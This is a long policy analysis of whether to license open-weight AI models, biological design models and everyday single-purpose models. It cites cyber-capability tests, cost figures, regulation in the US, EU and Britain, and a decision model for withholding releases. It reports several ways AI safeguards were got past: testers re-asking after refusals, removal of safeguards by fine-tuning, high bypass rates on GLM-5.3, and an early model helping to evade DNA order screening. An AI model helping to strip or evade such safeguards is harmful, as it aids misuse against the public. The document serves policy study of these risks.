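Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer suspend a customer's access, fix a safeguard for every user or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private, unmonitored machines.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training, called fine-tuning. AISI's testers seldom needed to fine-tune. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and that standard tests often miss the change.

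*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI's experience with other open models is consistent with these results.

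Contracts are a poor substitute for safeguards. Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes, according to Özcan and colleagues.

Hardware limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which anyone with a credit card can rent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year or less.

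### What users gain

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, responded in July 2026 after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face urgently needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the closed models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open model and the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies.

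Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving identified emergency teams a version that refuses fewer requests. Still, a safeguard that cannot distinguish an attacker from a victim has a real drawback, and Hugging Face now recommends keeping in reserve a vetted model that runs on one's own machines.

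Privacy also matters to many ordinary users, and open weights let a hospital analyze patient records on its own computers without sending them to a developer. The developer also cannot change or withdraw the hospital's copy, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight under the license requirement of June 2026. Safety researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and AISI uses open models for some of its own research.

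Open models are often cheaper than closed ones, for criminals as well as legitimate users, partly because any company can host them and compete on price. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The total economic benefit of open-weight models is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them and inferred the models' value from research on open-source software, which, according to one study, will contribute about 2.2 percent of national income in the long run. Open-weight models are widely used, since Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025. As with encryption, many users benefit only if they have their own copy.

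### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open-weight models for now. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act.

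The NTIA's choice to monitor open-weight models was a sensible response to uncertainty, but if officials discover that a published model is dangerous, they can only restrict the next one. Monitoring therefore works best if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the first dangerous one does limited damage.

The January 2025 export rule for the largest closed models, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, exempted published weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the moment. It also planned to apply a foreign availability test by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting their export achieves little when anyone can download a model as good.

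The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly so that people around the world would build on American ones. It left developers to choose between open and closed release. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Those controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but, as Commey points out, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

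The exemption of August 2026 continued this policy. Three people familiar with the review framework described the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American press reports, officials may still review an open model later if its abilities jump. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how large a jump would prompt a review. Open-source developers could not ask because the White House largely left them out of its preview, as Stan reports.

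### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes the weights and lets people freely use, change and share the model does not have to produce the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk," which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Some strong open models took fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, but only if it knows about the model.

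The Commission can order a recall of models above the threshold, but a recall has little effect once people have downloaded the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on the model.

The British House of Commons committee's case for requiring evidence of safety before release is stronger for open weights than for a service, because a service wrongly judged safe can still be withdrawn. But Britain could not effectively stop its residents from downloading a model that a Chinese company has published.

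### The marginal-risk test

A dangerous use of an open model does not by itself justify a license, because the user might have done the same harm without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test for whether a model adds risk. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides an example. It describes an experiment with GLM-5.3 on the period between Mozilla publishing a security fix for its Firefox web browser and users receiving it.

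1. **Identify the threat.** A criminal lures people to a web page that steals their files and saved passwords.
2. **Estimate the risk without the model.** Skilled hackers could already study a published fix to discover the flaw it repairs.
3. **Consider the existing defenses.** Firefox normally updates itself, which closes the hole once the update arrives.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.
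5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Mozilla could ship its fixes sooner after publishing them.
6. **State the assumptions.** The attacker must still get victims to visit the page, for instance.

The experiment gives strong evidence that the attack is possible and cheap. To find the marginal risk, a regulator would also need to know what the attack costs with an older open model, a closed model or a hired expert. If criminals would carry out 100 such attacks a year without GLM-5.3 and 130 with it, the model adds 30 attacks a year. If defenders also used it to find and fix flaws and the total fell to 90, the marginal risk would be negative.

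The test can mislead regulators who compare each model only with the one before it. If each new open model raises yearly harm by 10 percent, every increase looks small, but ten releases multiply the harm by about 2.6. Regulators should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and comparing their release dates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used this method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

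| Tester and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Overall ability, using outside data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
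| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The other was a set of simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so success would not prove that a model could attack a well-defended target such as a bank.

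In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months. The gap probably narrowed over the following year, but it is unclear whether it has kept narrowing. Epoch AI's figure for October 2026 is larger than AISI's for July, though the two used different tests. Closed models also improved sharply in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

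Open models had not fully matched that jump by July. In a joint test by British and American officials, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models.

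The open-weight model GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap with closed models in cyberattack ability. Fasano and colleagues compare it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on their own, which would make the gap only about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both may be right, since two models can have the same kind of ability but succeed at different rates. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

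These gaps start from a closed model's release date, so they leave out any stronger models that companies keep for internal use. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, which may make a model look closer to the frontier than it is in everyday work.

### Reviewing closed models and exempting open ones

If irreversibility were the only criterion, the White House would have exempted the wrong models from review. The best defense of the exemption is that open models trail closed ones. When an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, officials have usually had several months to study closed models at that level, and defenders have had the same time to use them. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 software flaws with Mythos Preview before a comparable open model appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues. A review would also cover only American developers, whose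 open models are not the strongest, and would slow them down while users downloaded Chinese models. Government testers also have limited time, which they can best spend on the models most likely to surprise them.

This defense is reasonable for most open models today, but it justifies exempting them only because they trail the frontier. An American company could publish a frontier model, and the current exemption would cover it even though none of these reasons applied. The exemption also gives developers who dislike the review a reason to release a model openly, which can't be undone. And a closed model with safeguards is less dangerous than an equally capable open model without them, so officials who have reviewed the closed model still have more to learn about the open one.

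A better exemption would cover any model, open or closed, that is no more capable than one already available for download. Officials would then review the rare open model that exceeded that level. If Xinhua is right that a jump in ability can trigger a review, the White House may already intend something similar, and it could make this clear by publishing the rule.

### A model of withholding

Commey gives the argument about delay a mathematical form. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defense, and it can choose one of four policies:

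- keep the model closed;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish it at once with safeguards;
- publish it at once with almost none.

The choice between licensing a model and releasing its weights openly matters to three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as hostile governments, can steal the model, build their own or use a foreign one. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals, can also find substitutes, but usually more slowly. Amateur attackers mostly wait for something easy to download.

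The model assumes that each of the first two groups has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If a group finds one at an average rate of λ per year, the probability that it has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

Commey's illustrative annual rates of obtaining a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year without publication, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model then would newly equip the other 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publication gives more new capability to the slower group. But amateurs gain nearly the full benefit because they had almost no other way to get the capability.

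Withholding can therefore only delay sophisticated attackers. In the simplest version of the model, the share of their harm that it prevents is

ρ / (λ + ρ),

where ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year, so that harm a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as harm today. The table applies the formula to several average waits.

| Average wait for a substitute | Share of sophisticated attackers' harm prevented |
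|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% |
| 7 months | 17% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 64% |

Publishing is better than withholding if its net gains exceed the harm that withholding would prevent. Net gains are the other gains from publishing, minus the extra harm by amateurs and any irreversible loss. Suppose sophisticated attackers could do $100 billion of harm with the model over time, and a rival is about seven months behind. Withholding would prevent $17 billion of that harm, so the net gains from publishing would have to exceed $17 billion. With a two-year lead, they would have to exceed $41 billion. A lower discount rate reduces these figures, because a delay of a few months matters less relative to gains that last for years.

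In the full version of Commey's model, large gaps in capability are disproportionately harmful. With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give the AI model to defenders first and publish it after 1.72 years, but publishing immediately with safeguards does nearly as well. Across the 2,048 combinations of assumptions Commey then tried, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, giving defenders access first in 31.3 percent, staying closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

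These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Widening the range raised the share of cases in which staying closed was best to 32.3 percent, and narrowing it cut the share to 7.7 percent. The patterns across cases are more informative. Staying closed was best in only 2.5 percent of cases when amateurs did little harm, but in 38.2 percent when they did a lot. Even safeguards that experts can remove were often worthwhile, because they discouraged amateurs.

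### When rivals publish anyway

If a hostile government already has an equally good model, withholding does nothing to its abilities. Publication is then better if

(extra benefit + better defense − extra misuse) / ρ > irreversible loss,

where the terms on the left are yearly amounts. Suppose publication brings $2 billion a year in ordinary benefits and $3 billion in better defense, but lets amateurs do $4 billion more harm. The net gain of $1 billion a year is worth about $2.9 billion over time at Commey's discount rate. Publication is then worthwhile if the irreversible loss is smaller than that.

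The case for licensing an American open-weight model depends partly on whether a comparable foreign model is secret or published. If only a foreign government has the model, an American release would still give amateurs a lot they couldn't otherwise get. If a company such as Z.ai has published it, amateurs can already download it, so an American release would add almost no misuse or irreversible loss. A second open model would also bring smaller benefits, but blocking it through licensing would protect hardly anyone.

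The main weakness of this reasoning is that it treats the speed of rivals as fixed. A company that publishes the best open model also gives its rivals something to study and build on, which could bring forward the next dangerous release. If so, the argument that rivals would have published anyway may hold for this model but not for the next one. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, or how long real attackers take to find a substitute. The gaps between release dates are only a rough guide to that time, because a particular group may still find an available model too hard to run.

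### Filtering, staged release and delay

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and users cannot extract it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but performed normally on others. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on as many as 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so a user with the right papers could get around part of the protection. The models were also small, and a much more capable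 one might infer some of the missing knowledge.

Filtering is better suited to biology than to hacking. A model can be an excellent assistant for most purposes without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. But finding flaws in programs takes largely the same skill as writing and repairing them, so removing that skill would take away one of the main reasons to use the model.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also test what a determined user could make the model do. OpenAI did this in 2025 by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to be dangerous. It released the original models after judging that even the altered versions fell short of its own danger threshold. The altered version is the right one to test, since users can make the same changes.

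Staged release gives others time to prepare. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. By then, other researchers had released a copy. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish Kimi K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners examine the model.

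Two weeks is probably too short to help many defenders. Commey's formula for the chance that a selected defender is ready before attackers get a substitute and before publication is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their preparations and τ is the delay in years. Suppose defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5, Commey's starting value) and attackers take six months to find a substitute (λ = 2).

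| Delay before publication | Chance that a defender is ready in time |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 3 months | 38% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| Never published | 56% |

At these rates, a six-month delay achieves most of what permanent secrecy would. Under the formula, a long pause is better than a ban when rivals are close, but only if somebody uses the pause. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the critic Papadatos, who points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. A hospital without staff to install the repairs gains little from access to a model.

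A fixed delay behind the frontier would turn this into a general rule. A developer could publish any model once closed models of equal ability had been on sale for, say, six months. Chinese developers already trail by about that much without any rule. An American rule would therefore mainly affect a company that had caught up with the frontier and wanted to publish at once, the case the current exemption misses.

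### When a license would be worthwhile

Some of the criteria favor licensing open-weight models, and others favor open diffusion. These models could do as much harm as closed ones, and publication is permanent. There is a choke point before publication because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and officials can easily see whether one has posted its weights online. But many people benefit from having their own copy, and the best substitutes come from companies beyond the reach of American law. In the decision rule, the share of harm averted by an American license is close to zero for any model that a Chinese company has already matched.

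The free-speech objection to licensing is also stronger for open weights than for a service, because publishing weights resembles Daniel Bernstein's attempt to publish his encryption code. Unlike code, though, a model's billions of numbers can't be read to learn an idea. A court might still protect publication, especially by researchers, so a license for open weights would need at least the same legal safeguards as one for closed models.

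The government should require nothing beyond ordinary law for most open-weight models. A large developer about to publish a model more capable than any already available for download should notify the testing agency and share test results from a deliberately altered version. The agency would need more than the 30 days suggested for a closed service, because it could not suspend an open model after its release.

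For hacking, requiring permission to publish a model would become reasonable if the model, with its safeguards removed, could both break into well-defended networks on its own and do so about six months ahead of every other published model. At the defenders' average pace in the example, roughly 46 percent would be ready within three months and 71 percent within six, so a much shorter lead would end before most of them were ready. The requirement could simply be that the developer wait before publishing.

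A biological threshold should depend more on ability and less on lead time. A specific license would be justified if, in controlled trials, amateurs using the altered model completed the difficult steps of making a pandemic virus much more often than amateurs using existing tools. Vaccines take longer to reach everyone than software repairs, and few people need this ability, so even a delay of a few months could be worthwhile. The developer could still publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. If an equally dangerous model were already available from abroad, the license would lose most of its value, and controls on companies that make DNA to order would be more useful.

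## Specialized AI models

Specialized AI models each do one kind of task. Some design proteins or whole genomes, and a few of these might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Others sort email, score loan applications or look for tumors in scans. Nearly all are far smaller than a leading chatbot, so a regulator cannot tell from a model's size or generality whether it needs a license.

For most biological models, controls on hazardous data and on the supply of DNA would prevent more harm than licensing the models. For everyday models, rules work best when they apply to how the model is used, because the same software can have trivial effects in one setting and seriously affect someone's life in another.

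### What biological design models do

A genome model learns by predicting which of DNA's four letters comes next in a sequence, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next word in a text. After enough training, it can estimate whether changing a letter is likely to damage a gene, and can write new DNA. Protein design models work on the molecules that genes encode. A drug researcher might use one to find a small protein that sticks to a virus and blocks it.

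Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, is among the largest genome models. According to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, it has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can predict which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful, although it wasn't trained for that task. The Microbiologist reports that its weights, code and training data are all public.

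Genome models have also designed working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. About 5.6 percent of the designs in one experiment worked, according to ScienceBlog. *From prompts to genomes* cautions that a sequence can look fluent but not function as a living thing, so laboratories still have to test each design.

By the usual estimate, training the larger Evo 2 took

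6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Evo 2's training compute is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and about a forty-fifth of California's. Yet Evo 2 may be more useful on questions about DNA than a chatbot many times its size, because it was trained almost entirely on DNA. Narrower models can cost even less. *GENERator* (2025) describes a model that writes DNA well for plants, animals and other complex organisms without enormous scale or cost.

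President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The larger Evo 2 model would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Evo 2 came out.

### What Evo 2's makers left out

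The Evo 2 team removed viruses that infect eukaryotes from the model's training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. In the team's tests, the model performed poorly on these viruses and did no better than chance on some tasks, according to ScienceBlog. When the researchers asked for the sequences of viruses that infect humans, the model produced only random DNA, BioNews reports.

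These checks show that leaving out data weakens the model as released, but not what someone could do by changing it, which matters more when the weights are public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested this on the smaller Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They concluded that excluding data may be weak protection by itself, since users could restore part of the missing ability. This is less encouraging than the result O'Brien and Casper's team got by filtering text for language models. But Wei and colleagues measured predictions on a computer and did not make any viruses. Even the improved predictions matched laboratory measurements only weakly, and some of the missing knowledge was hard to recover.

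Excluding data is a weak safeguard, but it still stops casual misuse. It has little effect on most research, because a scientist studying wheat or gut bacteria does not need data on human viruses. It does hinder vaccine researchers somewhat. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses, the ones vaccine researchers most want to understand.

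### How few models have safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent, or about 11, had any safeguards. Many of the others probably need none, since a model that predicts how a harmless enzyme folds is of little use to a terrorist.

A second study in the same report is more worrying because it also considered the danger. It rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of these were fully open source. So about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both hazardous and free for anyone to download. The sample was probably small, since 8 out of 13 tools would be 61.5 percent, and the ratings depend on the researchers' judgment.

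One reason for the lack of safeguards is that a genome model simply continues a string of letters, with no information about who is asking or why. A chatbot, by contrast, can be trained to refuse a request for help with a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that preventing misuse of these models must therefore depend mostly on outside controls. Another reason is that many of the tools come from university groups, which seldom have a safety department.

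### Proposals for controlled access

The most common proposal is to restrict only the most dangerous models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes a version in which officials would identify the riskiest biological tools and require their developers to assess the danger. Developers might then have to give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. The study also describes the alternative of accepting that capable tools will spread and strengthening society's defenses instead.

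The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has developed a way to screen users' requests to protein design tools, according to its *Risky Business*. It has also recommended tiers of access based on both the risk of the request and the user's credentials. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents software that implements several of NTI's recommendations. The program checks each design, attaches a signed record of the result and applies different rules to different users. However, it leaves another system to confirm who the users are, and no authority yet provides one. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a student at a little-known university counts as a legitimate researcher.

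OpenAI already limits GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to eligible organizations that apply through a "trusted-access program," according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). The program became available worldwide in September 2026. OpenAI is in effect issuing specific licenses, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can do so because it keeps the weights, whereas Evo 2's developers released theirs and have no list of users to check.

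Other researchers, writing in *Science* in February 2026, proposed controlling biological data by sorting it into levels of hazard, as laboratories are sorted by containment. Nearly all data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the most sensitive data. The main difficulty is that databases have published virus genomes for decades, and nobody can recall the copies. Controls would therefore be most useful for new data, especially laboratory measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous, which are expensive to produce and come from relatively few places.

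*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that governments should use the period when a new capability is still under embargo, and that tests during this period should account for what a model could do if it were trained on more biological data. A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot easily judge a model when they are not allowed to see its training data.

Some researchers who build these models think the danger is smaller than the proposals imply. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model for studying viruses, kept viral data partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its collection infect people. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* trained its models on human pathogens but argues that these models analyze sequences and are poorly suited to writing new ones. Both arguments are reasonable for these models. They would not justify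 exempting a model built to design human viruses, but they are good reasons not to regulate every model trained on viral data.

Small academic teams would also struggle most to comply, because they could not easily run a service that vets every user. A research agency could help by paying for shared computers where approved scientists can use the hazardous models. It could also make safeguards a condition of its grants, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA research.

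### General-purpose models that design proteins

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. In laboratory tests, some designs bound to each of five targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. If a general-purpose model can do this work, a rule that covers only specialized models may fail to address the danger.

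凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialized models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19 percent, but the two figures come from different experiments and are only roughly comparable. If both rates held for the same target, a laboratory would need to test about 20 GPT-6.2 designs or about 11 RFdiffusion designs for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, a difference that a drug company would hardly notice.

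GPT-6 models did better at redesigning existing antibodies. When they rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed these results from the computer test in a laboratory.

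General-purpose models can also run the specialized ones. Anthropic reported in August that two of its Claude models had installed open-source protein design programs and used them to plan whole projects with no human help on design decisions. Of the 1,320 resulting proteins, 354 (27 percent) bound to their targets. Scientists once needed considerable training to use such programs, so a capable assistant makes each open tool useful to more people. Withholding a tool's code may also achieve less than it used to. SecureBio, which tests AI for biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model was very good at reproducing published biological tools when its safety filters were off.

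These results undercut any rule that regulates models by how developers train them. The same objection applies to regulating crops by breeding method. A rule based on what a model can do would cover both GPT-6 and a small genome model.

Open specialized models still need separate attention because, unlike closed general-purpose models, they lack safeguards that the developer can repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a repair. An early version of the model, tested with its outer filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

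None of the proteins in these experiments was a weapon. Many medicines work by binding to a target, and designing a protein that binds falls far short of making a pathogen that spreads. The experiments show that general-purpose models are catching up at protein design, but they provide much less evidence about viruses.

### Why everyday models are regulated by use

Spam filters and credit scores show why a license for the model would make little sense at the harmless end of the range. Both can use the same formula, called logistic regression:

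probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a total of points. A spam filter adds points for phrases such as "claim your prize" and subtracts them if the recipient has written to the sender before. A lender adds points for missed payments and subtracts them for years of steady income. If the total is 2, both programs give a probability of 88 percent, one that the message is junk and the other that the borrower will default. An error by the filter hides a newsletter, while an error by the lender may cost a family its house.

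An official who inspected only the formula could not tell which was which. The formula is also in every statistics textbook, so officials cannot control access to it. But the bank has an address, money to lose, and loan records it is required to keep. Rules on use work well when the user is a business that officials can inspect, but they work badly against someone who wants to make a pathogen, because that person will hide the plan from regulators.

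Liability alone would leave some harms from everyday models uncorrected. A bank can usually afford to pay damages, but an applicant rejected because of a model's faulty score may never learn of the error, and so never sue. Shavell treats the chance that an injurer will escape suit as a reason for regulation, and here it justifies some rules that apply before harm occurs. American lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision if they ask.

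### Medical devices in the United States

A company needs no permission to train a model that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, or to publish a paper about it. If the company wants to sell the model to hospitals for diagnosis, the model becomes a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk. Before selling one, its maker usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and performance to a device already on the market. The lung company would find an earlier X-ray program, test its own model on suitable images and send the results to the FDA. The agency can refuse, so this is a specific license, but the hospital that buys the program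 does not need one. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can follow another route, and a Class III device needs clinical evidence.

A company might sell hospitals one model that reads X-rays and another that schedules X-ray appointments. In 2016, Congress excluded software for running a health care facility from the definition of a medical device, along with software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without claiming to treat a disease. The scheduling model therefore needs no authorization, even if it is larger and more complex than the one that reads X-rays.

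The FDA's list of authorized AI devices grew from 1,451 entries at the end of 2025 to 1,614 when the agency updated it on September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete. Most of the devices are for radiology and other image-based fields, as AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent of the 1,247 devices then listed had come through the equivalence route.

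This route is quick because the FDA does not have to review each device from scratch. Its weakness is that small differences between successive devices may add up until a new product has little in common with the original. AI devices can also change after they are sold. Companies used to have to submit a new application each time they wanted to retrain a model in a way that changed it significantly. Since 2022, they have been able to submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make any of the changes it describes without applying again.

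General-purpose chatbots expose a larger gap in rules based on use. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Yet a patient can upload an X-ray to a chatbot and ask what is wrong. Whether device rules apply depends largely on the maker's intended purpose, so a developer that does not offer its chatbot for diagnosis can generally avoid them, even if customers use it that way. The FDA has asked for public comment on how to assess generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

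### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also grades everyday systems by use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, law enforcement, border control and access to essential services, a category that covers most credit scoring of individuals. The list does not include ordinary spam filters or programs that banks use to detect fraud, even if a bank built its fraud detector with the same method as its credit score.

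A company that sells a credit-scoring system will have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. The company will assess its own compliance before putting the system on the market, which makes the law closer to a safety standard than to a license. An AI system that reads medical images faces a stricter check, because European device law usually requires an independent body to certify it, and that body can refuse.

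These duties do not apply yet. The original law set start dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, which Cooley says entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed both dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones.

| Type of system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk use | Credit scoring, hiring | December 2, 2027 |
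| AI in a regulated product | Medical image reader | August 2, 2028 |

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the delay was meant to allow standards and guidance to be ready before the duties began. Such delays are a drawback of regulating by use, since each use needs its own standard, just as electrical inspectors needed a finished wiring code. Borrowers have some protection in the meantime, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under privacy law if the lender relies on it heavily.

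The same amending law added a ban that also depends on use. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Image generators in general remain legal.

### Where to place the control

The criteria from the historical cases point to different controls for the two kinds of model.

| Criterion | Biological design models | Everyday single-purpose models |
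|---|---|---|
| Worst harm one actor can do | Possibly an epidemic, if many other steps succeed | Many wrong decisions about individuals |
| Choke point | New hazardous data and DNA suppliers | The business that sells or uses the system |
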